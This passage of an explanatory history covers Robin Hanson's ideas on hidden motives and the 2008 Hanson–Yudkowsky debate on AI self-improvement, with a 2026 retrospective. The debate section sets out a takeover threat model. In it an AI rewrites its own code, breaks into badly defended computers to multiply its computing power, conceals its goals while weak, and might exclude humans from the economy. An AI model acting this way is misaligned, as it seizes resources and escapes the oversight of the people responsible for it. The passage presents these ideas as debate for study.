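LessWrong was busy for several years and then faded after about 2013, when Yudkowsky turned to writing fiction and Alexander started his own blog. By 2015 it had only a fraction of its former activity. It recovered after a full-time team rebuilt it in late 2017.

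Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog, apart from a period in 2012 and 2013 when Katja Grace, Rob Wiblin and Carl Shulman joined him so that he could work on a book. Its subject had already drifted from correcting biases towards why people have them. It is now a newsletter with tens of thousands of subscribers, billed as a blog on "why we believe and do what we do, why we pretend otherwise".

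## Hidden motives and the near and far modes, from 2007

Hanson argued on the blog that biased beliefs win other people's approval. If so, people have a reason to keep them, and also a reason not to notice what they gain, because a sincere person is more persuasive. This would explain why training removes only part of a bias, and why so many people have the self-favouring prior that Hanson and Cowen complained about. From about 2007 Hanson extended the argument from beliefs to behaviour, and came to doubt the stated purposes of whole areas of life.

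### "X is not about Y"

The Overcoming Bias post *Homo Hypocritus Signals* contains Hanson's best-known list, which opens with "Food isn't about Nutrition" and continues through marriage, charity, church and medicine to politics. He means that people name one function as the main reason for an activity, while another function explains more of what they do.

The hidden function is usually signalling, which is behaviour that shows others a quality such as loyalty, wealth or intelligence. A signal has to be hard to send, or everybody would send it. Suppose a degree raises a graduate's lifetime earnings by $60,000. It costs a diligent student $40,000 in fees and effort, but it costs a lazy one $80,000 because he needs tutors and has to repeat exams. Only the diligent student enrols, so employers are right to pay graduates more even if the course taught them nothing useful. The economist Michael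 Spence worked out this logic in 1973.

The case that school isn't about learning starts with facts that are odd if students pay to learn. Students cheer when a teacher cancels class. Employers pay graduates much more than people who drop out just before finishing. Hardly anyone sits in on classes for free, as Hanson did at Stanford. These facts make sense if students mainly want the certificate. Hanson's method is to collect such puzzles, propose a hidden motive, and ask whether it explains more of them than the official motive does. The method can't show that schools teach nothing, and a future engineer may want the knowledge as well as the certificate.

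### Why people would deceive themselves

Bragging looks bad, which gives people a reason to hide their motives from others, but Hanson thought this reason was too weak to explain why people also hide their motives from themselves. In his Overcoming Bias post *Homo Hypocritus*, he looked for a stronger reason among nomadic foragers. Primates that live in larger groups have larger brains, apparently because managing alliances and rivals takes intelligence. But human foragers punish bragging, giving orders and hoarding food, sometimes with exile or death. If everyone gets a fair share, scheming should bring little benefit, yet humans have the largest brains of any primate.

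Hanson answers that the rules are vague in places. A hunter must share his meat, but nobody has settled how much of which cut counts as sharing. A clever person can stay just within a rule, choose whose offences to report, or gather friends who will describe a doubtful act favourably. Most groups also forbid deliberate evasion, so a rule-bender is safest if he sincerely believes he is following the rules. Hanson described the idea to the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, known for his theory linking brain size to social life, who said it was close to his own view.

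As evidence, Hanson notes that people seem to like complicated rules. Foragers often forbid marriage between relatives far too distant for inbreeding to cause genetic problems, and they punish sorcery without concrete proof. But this evidence is weak, since rules also become vague because nobody can foresee every case. The theory explains how self-deception could have been useful, but it does not show how common self-deception is.

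Hanson applies the same idea to status. In a passage that Econlib (2009) quotes, he argues that people show dominance by telling others what to do, but don't notice this and believe they are being altruistic.

### Medicine as a way of showing care

When Charles II of England fell ill in February 1685, his doctors made him swallow a toxic metal, blistered his scalp and attached pigeon droppings to his feet. He died within days. *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (80,000 Hours, 2018) uses the story to introduce Hanson's view that the doctors had a motive besides curing the king. They wanted everyone to see that they had done all they could, and mild treatment would not have shown this.

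Hanson sets out the theory in *Showing that you care* (2008). He spent more than a decade trying to publish it, according to Econlib (2008), before it appeared in *Medical Hypotheses*, a journal that then printed speculative papers without peer review. He assumes that our ancestors gained status from having allies, could not be sure which allies would stay, and judged loyalty partly by who helped whom in a health crisis. If a man broke his leg and couldn't hunt for weeks, the rest of the band could see who was a reliable ally by who fed him. Hanson argues that people inherited a strong urge to give and receive care, which doesn't depend much on whether the care works.

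The table sets some of the puzzles from the paper and from his later book beside his explanation and a more ordinary one.

| Puzzle | If medicine shows care | A more ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People with free care use much more of it but are hardly healthier | Those who provide care want to show concern, so they go on after it stops helping | Patients accept treatments of little value when someone else pays |
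| Few patients ask for a hospital's or doctor's results | A gift earns credit for visible quality, such as a famous name | The results are hard to find and interpret |
| Families choose drastic treatment for the dying when cheap palliative care usually prolongs life as well | Refusing treatment looks like desertion | Relatives hope for a recovery and don't know the statistics |
| Rich countries spend a larger share of income on medicine, but rich people within a country do not | People judge care by what others around them receive | Insurance gives rich and poor in one country similar care |
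| Placebos make people feel better | Treatment reassures patients that they have allies | Patients expect to improve |

The Overcoming Bias post *Placebos Show Care* develops the last row. Fighting an infection takes energy, so a body might hold back its full immune response until food and safety are assured. A pill could signal that safety, even though pills seldom did much good, because a person who brings medicine will probably bring food too. The explanation is ingenious, and it predicts that a placebo should work better when it comes from a devoted relative than from a machine.

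Hanson's strongest point is that he covers every puzzle in the table with one set of assumptions, while the explanations in the last column need five. However, insurance and ignorance certainly exist, whereas the inherited urge is a guess about prehistory. The number of puzzles explained doesn't settle how much weight to give that difference.

### What the RAND experiment found

Hanson relies heavily on the RAND health insurance experiment to argue that extra medicine does little good. Starting in 1974, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, randomly assigned about 5,800 people in about 2,000 families to different insurance plans for three or five years. One plan made all care free. Others charged families 25%, 50% or 95% of each bill, up to a yearly limit that depended on income and never exceeded $1,000. Random assignment matters because people who choose generous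 insurance are often already sicker.

Families who paid 95% of their medical bills spent about 30% less on medicine than families with free care. The researchers found no significant difference on most measures of health for the average person. Free care did improve eyesight, mainly through glasses, and lowered blood pressure among poor people with high blood pressure. The researchers estimated that better control of blood pressure reduced the risk of death by about 10% among those at high risk.

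In his 2007 essay "Cut Medicine in Half", Hanson went much further. He extrapolated from the experiment's 30% cut to a 50% cut for the whole United States, because the country spends far more than others without obvious gains in health. A reader of Astral Codex Ten quotes him as claiming that this would do no substantial net harm to health and would be worth as much as an 8% pay rise. ThinkProgress' *The Trouble With Medicine* judged the figure overstated but agreed that much medical spending is wasted.

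The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the yearly limit protected every family from a ruinous bill. Someone with a serious illness soon reached the limit, and all further care was free. RAND therefore compared free care with insurance that made patients pay for minor care. Patients who had to pay also cut useful treatments about as much as useless ones, so the experiment doesn't show how to remove only the waste.

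The experiment was also too small to detect modest effects on survival. Suppose 20 out of 2,000 people would die during the experiment without free care, and free care prevents a tenth of these deaths, leaving 18. Chance alone typically changes such a count by four or five. Benefits to a few people also barely change a group's average. If free care leads one more person in twenty to take a drug that lowers blood pressure by ten points, the average falls by only half a point. Medicine has also changed since then. Statins, the most widely used drugs for lowering cholesterol, reached American patients only in 1987.

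### Alexander's criticism and Hanson's reply

In 2024 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and rationalist blogger, attacked the whole argument on Astral Codex Ten, writing that Hanson "more or less believes medicine doesn't work". He considered the milder reading, that additional care does little, but rejected it because of passages such as one in which Hanson compares modern confidence in medicine to Europe's confidence in bloodletting in 1600. Alexander argued that medicine and better access to it do improve health, and that people who think otherwise have misread the experiments.

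In *Response to Scott Alexander on Medical Effectiveness*, Hanson denied holding the view that Alexander attacked. Astral Codex Ten's *Response to Hanson On Health Care* quotes a passage from Hanson's own book that says medicine today is "often very effective" and credits vaccines and emergency care with saving lives. Alexander added a note to his post saying that Hanson considered the summary inaccurate. Hanson's claim is about what a country loses by spending less on medicine, and he accepts that some of the lost care does good.

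The two then argued about newer experiments. The American tax authority had sent letters to randomly chosen households that had paid a penalty for lacking health insurance, and recipients were more likely to buy it. Among middle-aged people, researchers found about one fewer death for every 1,650 letters. Hanson objected that the researchers had picked an age range that favoured this result, and Alexander was willing to set the study aside. In *Second Response to Alexander on Medicine*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson stressed a trial in the Indian state of Karnataka, where hospital insurance raised hospital use by 74% to 400% among 52,000 people over three and a half years, without an overall effect on health. This is better evidence for Hanson than RAND, but even a large percentage rise can involve few people, because most people don't enter hospital in a given year.

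Part of the trouble was the phrase "marginal medicine", which each study defines differently, as Hanson explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Hanson And Health Care*. In comparisons between regions, it means the treatments doctors give in places that spend more and omit in places that spend less. In an insurance experiment, it means the treatments patients skip when they have to pay. Disappointing results for both kinds of care don't show that a country could halve its spending, since the last tenth of spending may be worthless and the tenth before it valuable. In *Non-Hansonian medicine*, Kling suggests that Alexander's figures on cancer survival may reflect recent progress, which would also help reconcile his view with Hanson's.

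Alexander was wrong about what Hanson believed, but right that an experiment that finds no effect may have missed one. Whether or not an experiment finds an effect, it would not settle the question of motive. Charles II's doctors may have believed in their treatments, and a family that pays for useless surgery may trust the surgeon.

### Near and far modes

In November 2008, Hanson found a possible mechanism for hypocrisy in a *Science* essay by the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope. Cognition and Culture's *The view from afar* summarises the essay's claim, known as construal level theory, that people think more abstractly about things that are hypothetical or distant in time, space or social life. For example, a guest thinking about a wedding a year away pictures well-dressed people celebrating love, but the day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the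 hotel.

Hanson called the two styles near and far modes. The Overcoming Bias post *Near-Far Summary* describes each as a cluster, so that thinking about one distant thing brings other distant and abstract things to mind. In the first entry of *Our Thinking*, Arjun Panickssery's collection of Hanson's posts, Hanson expects people forecasting the distant future to be overconfident, neglect practical obstacles, and imagine a global conflict with a united enemy. He thinks they overlook the likelier prospect of varied, quirky creatures who mostly get along. He adds that a biased expectation can still turn out to be true.

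Hanson's own contribution was to explain why the two modes disagree. In the Overcoming Bias post *A Tale Of Two Tradeoffs*, he argues that a mind must make good decisions and also make a good impression, and that running a separate mind for each would take too many resources. Detailed thinking also takes effort, so people save it for things close at hand, where mistakes matter more. Opinions about distant matters have few consequences for the person who holds them, but other people notice them. The mind can therefore use rough, abstract thinking to look good and detailed thinking to act well. If only decisions mattered, its rough estimates should match its detailed ones on average, but a social creature benefits when they differ, provided that it doesn't notice.

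He thought this explained why people value particular foreign-born colleagues but oppose immigration, why they say they care about future generations but save nothing for them, and why they say they want to lose weight but don't. A reader objected that dieters know about this conflict and discuss it constantly, which is hard to reconcile with a hypocrisy that depends on staying hidden.

Rationalist writers adopted the vocabulary quickly. LessWrong Wiki's *Near/far thinking* lists posts by several of them alongside Hanson's. Some disputed the evolutionary story. One critic proposed that the modes conflict because any large set of beliefs is hard to keep consistent, and because abstract thinking may have evolved too recently for the brain to integrate it fully. Hanson thought human hypocrisy was too detailed and sophisticated to be an accident. The critic answered that people also use computers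 in detailed and sophisticated ways, which nobody evolved to do. This weakens Hanson's argument considerably, though hypocrisy, unlike computing, has been useful for as long as people have had reputations.

Hanson was still extending the theory in 2022, when he used it to explain the sacred. He suggested that the members of a group all view a sacred thing in far mode, which lets them agree about it. If some saw it up close and others from a distance, they would see it differently. His example was American medicine, where people trust doctors without checking their incentives or track records.

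### The replications

Construal level theory has done badly in large tests. In *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022), a Replication Index blogger reanalysed the published results, found no credible evidence of an effect, and predicted that a planned international replication would find only very small ones. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues reported that replication, which had 11,775 participants at 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions, in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2025).

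Participants read about everyday actions such as locking a door and chose between a concrete description (putting a key in the lock) and an abstract one (securing the house). Each saw either a near or a distant version of the task. The table gives effects in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean that distance led people to choose more abstract descriptions, as the theory predicts.

| Distance | Near and distant versions | Original effect | New effect |
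|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | About 3 miles away or near a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | A similar or a dissimilar person | – | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | A 95% or a 5% chance | – | 0.03 |

An effect of 0.92 would put about 82% of the distant group above the near group's average. An effect of 0.08 puts 53% there, and no effect would put 50% there. The negative social result came from a flaw in the questionnaire. Its abstract descriptions tend to sound nicer, and people described a person like themselves more kindly. Once the researchers corrected for this, the effect disappeared.

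*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary defending the theory, attributes the result to inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing instructions, and reports a new study that did find an effect of time. But Calderon and colleagues got nearly the same estimates after removing the 17% who failed a comprehension check, and found no sign that language or country mattered. The questionnaire also detected a large effect (1.42) when experimenters told people directly to think abstractly. A better objection is that the questionnaire measures only some aspects of abstraction. Even so, *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports that 19 of 20 randomly selected studies from this literature failed to replicate.

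These results undermine Hanson's forecasts about the future, which assume that one kind of distance brings the others to mind. His claim about hypocrisy requires only that people state nobler goals in the abstract than they pursue in detail, which could be true even if construal level theory is wrong. He found support for this claim in a 2014 paper whose participants rated their goals on a questionnaire as equally about themselves and others, but described mostly selfish goals when they told their own stories. That support rests on three studies, and the replications are a reason to run a larger test before relying on it.

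### *The Elephant in the Brain*

Hanson collected his ideas about hidden motives in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), written with Kevin Simler, a writer and software engineer. The elephant is the selfish part of the mind that nobody wants to discuss. The first part of the book explains why people would hide motives from themselves, and the second covers ten areas of life, including laughter, art, charity and politics. The book describes expensive medicine as an elaborate adult version of "kiss the boo-boo", as quoted in notes by the blogger Nat Eliason. In 2024, Hanson put the book's sales at 52,000 copies.

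Bryan Caplan, another George Mason economist, reviewed the book in *Elephant in the Brain on Religious Hypocrisy* on Bet On It. He called it "fundamentally right" but had objections to the chapter on religion, which finds a self-serving logic in even the humblest religious acts. In the Econlib version of the review (2018), Caplan asks about people who worship under persecution, or in secret with no one to impress.

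Quillette's review *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018) argues that the book gives readers little help with what it tells them about themselves, and that it calls for institutions that fit people's real motives without explaining how to build them. Hanson doesn't expect readers to change much. When the philosopher Agnes Callard raised the question in *Hidden Motives*, an episode of their podcast Minds Almost Meeting, he said most people would probably never see their own lives this way, but scholars who hold themselves to higher standards might, and could use the knowledge in policy. This hope fits poorly with his earlier argument that academics mostly try to impress each other.

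### Stories that fit anything

Signalling stories are easy to invent. Hanson once suggested that conservatives favour low taxes so that people who have worked hard can show off what they earned. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2009), who studies voting, thought Hanson's descriptions of conservatives and liberals were far from reality. A defender could even explain Caplan's secret believer, an apparent counterexample, by saying that she is practising sincerity for the day she meets other believers. If visiting a sick uncle signals loyalty and staying away signals confidence in his doctors, then visits are no more likely under the signalling theory than under its rivals, and by Bayes' rule a visit is not evidence for the theory.

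The theory therefore needs cases where it predicts little signalling, and Cowen pressed Hanson for some in *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018). One useful test is to remove the audience. If medicine mainly shows care, people should pay more for a brother's treatment when the rest of the family will hear about it. If they only want him to recover, whether the family hears should make no difference to what they pay.

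The same test helps with a second objection, that the reason a behaviour evolved is not the motive of the person doing it. Children like sweet food because sugar gave their ancestors energy, but a child who steals a biscuit isn't planning to store calories. A mother who sits up with a sick son may have inherited the urge from ancestors who gained allies by it, yet want only his recovery. Hanson himself assumes in his medical theory that people sincerely cared about their allies. If the mother would sit up with her son even when nobody could find out, it is misleading to call status her hidden motive.

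Many readers replied to Hanson that they, at least, gave to charity to help. In the Overcoming Bias post *‘About’ Isn’t About You*, he compares them to people who learn that the sky is the roof of a cave held up by trees, and only insist that they have always supported trees. He wanted them to ask what else would follow if he was right about most people. This is a fair answer to readers who claim to be exceptions, but not to the objection about motives, which applies to everyone.

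Rationalists called this kind of suspicion "Hansonian", though some preferred a less cynical explanation. One suggested that people who want to advance a cause may unconsciously replace the hard question of what would help with the easier question of what such people usually do. The easy answers tend to be prestigious, so the result looks like status-seeking. Another reader accepted the theory that medicine often serves to show concern, and could no longer fuss over friends' minor illnesses without feeling fake. The friends took the lack of fuss as a lack of concern.

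## The 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on artificial intelligence

In November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky began a long argument on Overcoming Bias about what would happen once machines could think as well as people. Yudkowsky thought one AI might improve its own design so quickly that it would soon be stronger than the rest of the world, an event he called "foom". Hanson also expected explosive growth, but thought many firms and owners would share it. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with selected comments and guest posts by Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller.

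Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, and both wanted somebody to work on making it friendly to people. But Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded program would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

### A mind that redesigns itself

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the difference between a thing and the process that improves it. Natural selection produced cats, but cats did not improve natural selection. Human brains produced science, and science led to more science, but the brains have changed little since people invented farming. But an AI that understood its own code could improve the part of itself that does the designing, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next.

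Yudkowsky had once asked what would happen to Moore's law, the tendency of computing power to double every 18 months or so, when computers were doing the research. If programs running on the newest chips took over the work and first doubled chip speed in 18 months, they would then think twice as fast. How long the next doubling took would depend on how much harder it was than the first.

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the first three doublings | Result |
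|---|---|---|
| The same | 18, 9 and 4.5 months | Chips reach their physical limits within 36 months |
| Twice as much | 18, 18 and 18 months | Steady exponential growth |
| Three times as much | 18, 27 and 40.5 months | Growth slows down |

Steady growth requires the two effects to cancel exactly, which Yudkowsky thought very unlikely. He expected a self-improving system to either stall or grow explosively. Hanson replied that in real economies dozens of factors speed each other up, yet total output still grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. This is a good reply, because a calculation with only two factors evidently leaves out whatever has kept growth steady for so long.

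Yudkowsky accepted that self-improving programs had always stalled. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, improved some of its own rules and then ran out of improvements. But he saw no reason why such programs should stall near the human level. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and blind natural selection produced them in a few million years with no sign of slowing down. Neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, while the chips of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. People also waste much of their thinking on silly ideas and red herrings. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

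Yudkowsky thought the dangerous point would come when an AI could do AI research as well as its makers. It might also break into badly defended computers on the internet and multiply its computing power overnight. He expected the intelligence explosion to take weeks or hours, though he later said his argument would still hold if it took two years. Hanson pointed out that two years might give everyone else a year to notice the AI and destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could stay secret for that long.

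None of this implies that a single AI would win. Yudkowsky expected one to win because the AI programs of 2008 had such different designs that they hardly ever shared what they had learned. An improvement to one program's code would not help a rival, let alone a human brain, so the gains would compound inside one project. He also doubted that AIs would remain specialists. A program that could do biology research like a human would need so much general machinery that it could learn other jobs too, just as an economy that can make toasters can make light bulbs.

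If Yudkowsky was right, the winner's goals would decide the future, and its behaviour while weak would reveal little about them. He wanted its builders to work out in advance how to give it goals that would last through every change to its code. Hanson warned that most people who took such a plan seriously would regard it as an act of war, however kind the intended goals. Yudkowsky answered that the builders should not impose their own values, and that he wanted the AI to work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

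### Farming, industry and the next jump

Hanson started from the growth of the world economy. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum a few months before the debate, he divided human history into three eras, each with a fairly steady growth rate.

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Doublings | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | 9 | |
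| Farming | About 900 years | 7 | About 250 times |
| Industry | About 15 years | 10 by 2008 | About 60 times |

If the industrial era lasts for about as many doublings as earlier eras did, another jump in the growth rate is already due. Hanson expected the economy to double every week to every month after that jump. His own numbers give a slower rate, since growth 60 to 250 times faster would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three months and three weeks.

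The shorter times match an earlier model. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In his preferred version, industry's underlying doubling time is 6.3 years, because the world is still in the middle of a slow transition, and the next doubling time is between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In a simpler version, the next doubling time is between 18 days and four years. The two versions have average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%, so the data give little reason to prefer either, and the precision of the forecast comes from the choice of formula.

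Two jumps are also very few to extrapolate from. Hanson told Yudkowsky there was a chance of between a quarter and a half that the pattern would not continue, but wrote in IEEE Spectrum that it would still be foolish to ignore the pattern.

### Why one project should not win

The pattern does not by itself show who gains from a jump. Hanson noted that farming and industry had spread to many groups, and he thought this happened mainly because information leaks. Competitors copy each other, share standards, and buy from the same suppliers, who gain when their customers do.

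Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. Despite its huge head start on the most powerful invention of the century, the team had lost most of its funding by the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting", because a mouse does not change its user's brain.

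Hanson then distinguished an AI system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, meaning the many small parts that developers can add or swap. If AI improved mainly by gaining content, and developers shared that content, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any project leaving the others behind. His favourite example was Cyc, a database into which Lenat's staff had typed millions of common-sense facts. Lenat had concluded from EURISKO that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little. Yudkowsky called nearly all of Cyc's knowledge fake. He said that a chimpanzee can learn to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is the capital of" and "France" without learning anything about France.

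An AI would need a great many insights in a row to win by architecture alone. Hanson imagined twenty, each doubling the system's effectiveness, and calculated that together they would multiply its power by a million. He thought that was nowhere near enough, because going from less than one human to more than the whole world would take over twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky replied that programmers would supply the early growth over some years, and that the AI would then need only two to six orders of magnitude to invent molecular manufacturing, from which the rest would follow. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, so Hanson's twenty insights would be enough by Yudkowsky's count. The two therefore also disagreed about how much a small lead in intelligence is worth, and neither had much evidence on that question.

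### Copying the brain

Hanson doubted that anyone would soon write a program that thinks like a person. He expected engineers to copy a brain first. They would scan a human brain finely enough to see every part of every neuron, model how each part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the model on a computer. They would need to understand how neurons work, but not how intelligence arises from them. He guessed in 2008 that this would take two to six decades.

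The first such emulation might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost a few thousand. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so cheap copies of skilled workers would transform the economy. Firms could make workers as fast as they needed them. The cost of a worker would fall with the cost of computing, and heavier use of computers would make them improve faster. Angle's *Brain emulation economies* (2015) places most of the activity in a few dense cities. Hanson expanded the scenario into a 2016 book, *The Age of Em*.

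Human wages could fall below what people need to live on. Hanson expected people to live comfortably anyway, because land and businesses would gain value about as fast as the economy grew. That would help only people who own land or businesses, or who get support from someone who does.

Hanson thought emulations would leave humans alone because they would depend on the same property laws to keep peace among themselves. Yudkowsky thought AIs that didn't care about people could easily agree to exclude such slow and useless partners from the system. Hanson answered that it is hard to rob one group of owners without making the others fear they will be next.

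### The outside view and its limits

The outside view means forecasting a case from the record of similar cases. Kahneman's textbook committee should have used it, and Yudkowsky recommended it for ordinary projects. He accepted that people can calculate the path of a moon rocket from its parts, even if nobody has flown one before. But he argued that neither method works for something new whose causes have changed. He thought the best method there was the "weak inside view", which means reasoning loosely from the causes and accepting only conclusions that the evidence strongly favours. For example, human engineers produced Moore's law, so he reasoned that engineers who thought a million times faster should produce faster progress, but he would not say how much faster.

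Hanson distrusted theories invented for a single distant case. He argued that new concepts are easy to make up, so people should test them on familiar things first. His own concepts came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had used them for decades. Yudkowsky replied that those researchers had studied only human economies. He also asked how anyone could have foreseen the effects of human intelligence using only ideas that had passed tests before humans existed. Hanson conceded that an observer before humans existed might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast.

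Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. He reasoned that if improvements to the improver matter most, growth should have jumped when people invented writing and science. But few early farmers could write, and writing did little for their crops. Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant to predict growth in output. He gave the example of a new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but needs 10% more food, which could leave fewer wolves. The example is sound, but if the theory does not predict output, it cannot be checked against the past in the most obvious way.

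Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which past developments were similar to AI. Grouping AI with farming and industry already assumes much of Hanson's conclusion. Yudkowsky grouped it with the first living things that copied themselves and the first human minds, and Hanson saw no reason to accept that grouping.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both believed that honest people who respect each other should not go on disagreeing as they did. Yudkowsky wrote that once two rationalists start to argue about which of them trusts himself too much, the discussion "trails off into psychoanalysis and noise". When they considered a referee, Yudkowsky suggested Miller, and Hanson suggested his colleague Garrett Jones, who studied intelligence and growth. But an economist's verdict could not have settled much, because Yudkowsky doubted that an economist's experience applied. Yudkowsky had the same difficulty with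 readers. In a comment on *The Weak Inside View*, he told one who simply extended Moore's law that he didn't know how to take the disagreement further.

### How AI risk became a central concern

The debate brought the dangers of AI to the attention of thousands of readers who had come to Overcoming Bias to learn about bias, though Yudkowsky had worked on the subject for years before the blog existed. His view also gave them a reason to care immediately. If a single project may suddenly overtake all the others, a few people who solve the problem of its goals beforehand could make an enormous difference. If Hanson is right, insurers, courts and regulators will have time to respond to accidents as they happen.

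The two debated again in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, according to LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky's institute released the book of the debate as a free download in 2013, with a new technical paper by Yudkowsky. Haggstrom (2013) thought the paper argued Yudkowsky's case more rigorously than the posts had. An economist at Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that progress would be gradual and decentralised, but was surprised that Hanson took superintelligence seriously at all.

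Meanwhile, the institute was recruiting. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a member of the institute's staff describes starting a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, so that people who came to its technical workshops would also think about strategy. Bostrom, another founder of Overcoming Bias, published the book in 2014 and brought the argument to a much larger audience.

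Hanson's side of the argument attracted fewer people. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later and could spend the resources on something else in the meantime. In *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022), he remarked that the discussion had become much larger and that nobody in it had engaged with him for years.

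Hanson returned to the subject after ChatGPT appeared. In *AI risk, again*, Hanson (2023) responds to people who called its makers irresponsible and wanted governments to slow AI down. He repeats his growth forecast, but on a longer timescale. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as now expecting a transition "sometime in the next few centuries", lasting about a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. That essay shares Yudkowsky's worries and is unpersuaded by Hanson's response.

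A month later, Hanson wrote about why people fear AI. In passages that Panickssery (2023) selected from his essay "What Are Reasonable AI Fears?", he attributes much of the alarm to prejudice against metal minds and to fear of change. This may be true of many people, but it doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. His arguments about the danger itself are harder to answer. The host of *Robin Hanson AI X Risk Debate*, who hoped to add a final chapter to the 2008 exchange, compared Hanson to a pufferfish because he backed every claim with a network of studies and supporting beliefs.

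### The predictions in 2026

Modern AI came from an approach neither man recommended. Language models such as ChatGPT are neural networks, programs that adjust billions of internal numbers until they predict their training text well. Companies improved them largely by adding data and computing power. In December 2008 Yudkowsky had mocked the similar idea of buying a computer as powerful as a brain and running the best neural network on it. He listed it among the ways people convince themselves that they can build AI without understanding intelligence. The companies' approach worked, which counts heavily against his belief that progress would depend on deep insight. He has since conceded that AI advanced faster and became general earlier than he had described to Hanson.

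Hanson did better on this point, since language models depend so heavily on accumulated human writing. But they learned from raw text, and Cyc's hand-typed facts played no part in the breakthrough. He also seems to have been wrong that brain emulation would come first. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while language models already do expert work in programming and mathematics. The same model does both, as Yudkowsky's toaster argument implied, whereas Hanson had put more weight on many systems with different content.

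On the sharing of gains, the record so far favours Hanson. Developers download and adapt trained models, and train new models on the output of old ones. Yudkowsky thought this kind of sharing of learned content would be very difficult. No laboratory has left the others behind either. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reports in his newsletter on a 2026 statement in which about 1,337 employees ask the American government to help them pace AI progress. The signatories include senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence. Several companies therefore have staff who think they are close enough to something dangerous to need help slowing down. This counts against the expectation of one secret project, but offers little reassurance about the danger itself.

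These companies also depend on the rest of the economy far more than the AI Yudkowsky imagined. Clark discusses an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that demand from AI systems could make computing more than ten times as expensive in the coming years. An AI that has to buy scarce chips cannot grow mainly by its own efforts, and its suppliers share in its success, as Hanson said they would. But the same shortage would undermine his emulation scenario, in which workers become cheap because computing does.

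Yudkowsky's central claim about self-improvement is still unresolved. AI laboratories use their own models to write code and run experiments, so part of the loop he described now exists, though people still direct it. The effect on progress depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last, the quantity in his Moore's law example. The growing share of research done by AI doesn't measure that quantity, because the laboratories have added chips and staff at the same time. Faster progress with chips and staff held fixed would be much better evidence for his claim.

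Yudkowsky has not become less worried. Aaronson (2026) announced a talk by Nate Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. In 2008, however, Yudkowsky wrote that it would count against his analysis if programmers pushed an AI smoothly up to average human ability without the AI redesigning itself. He thought this possible but unlikely, and something close to it has happened. He also said that such an AI should not keep improving smoothly past the level of a very smart human without an intelligence explosion, and a few more years may be enough to test that. Hanson's forecast of the next economic jump will take longer to check, since he now allows it a few centuries.

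## Betting and forecasting since 2009

Nobody can learn to forecast from questions that take centuries to settle, so readers of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong who wanted practice chose smaller ones, such as who would win an election or whether they would finish a thesis by June, and put a probability on each. Trading on such questions for money took longer to spread, but by 2026 it was an industry with billions of dollars in trades a month. Its customers bet mostly on sport, whereas Hanson had wanted the people who need an answer to pay for it.

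### Bet or change your mind

On LessWrong, anyone who made a confident prediction could expect an offer to bet on it, and declining suggested that they were less sure than they had sounded. In 2012, when the election forecaster Nate Silver drew criticism for offering a bet, Alex Tabarrok, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, called a bet "a tax on bullshit". Declining is only a rough sign of doubt, because people may also decline if they are poor, dislike risk, or suspect that a stranger so eager to bet knows something.

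In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not destroyed the world by the start of 2030. Yudkowsky needed the money in advance because he couldn't collect if the world ended. The bet is weaker evidence of his beliefs than it seems. If savings earn 2% a year above inflation, $100 grows to $129 in thirteen years, so anyone taking his side would expect to profit if they put the chance of doom above 35%. If savings earn 5.5%, even someone who thought doom impossible would break even.

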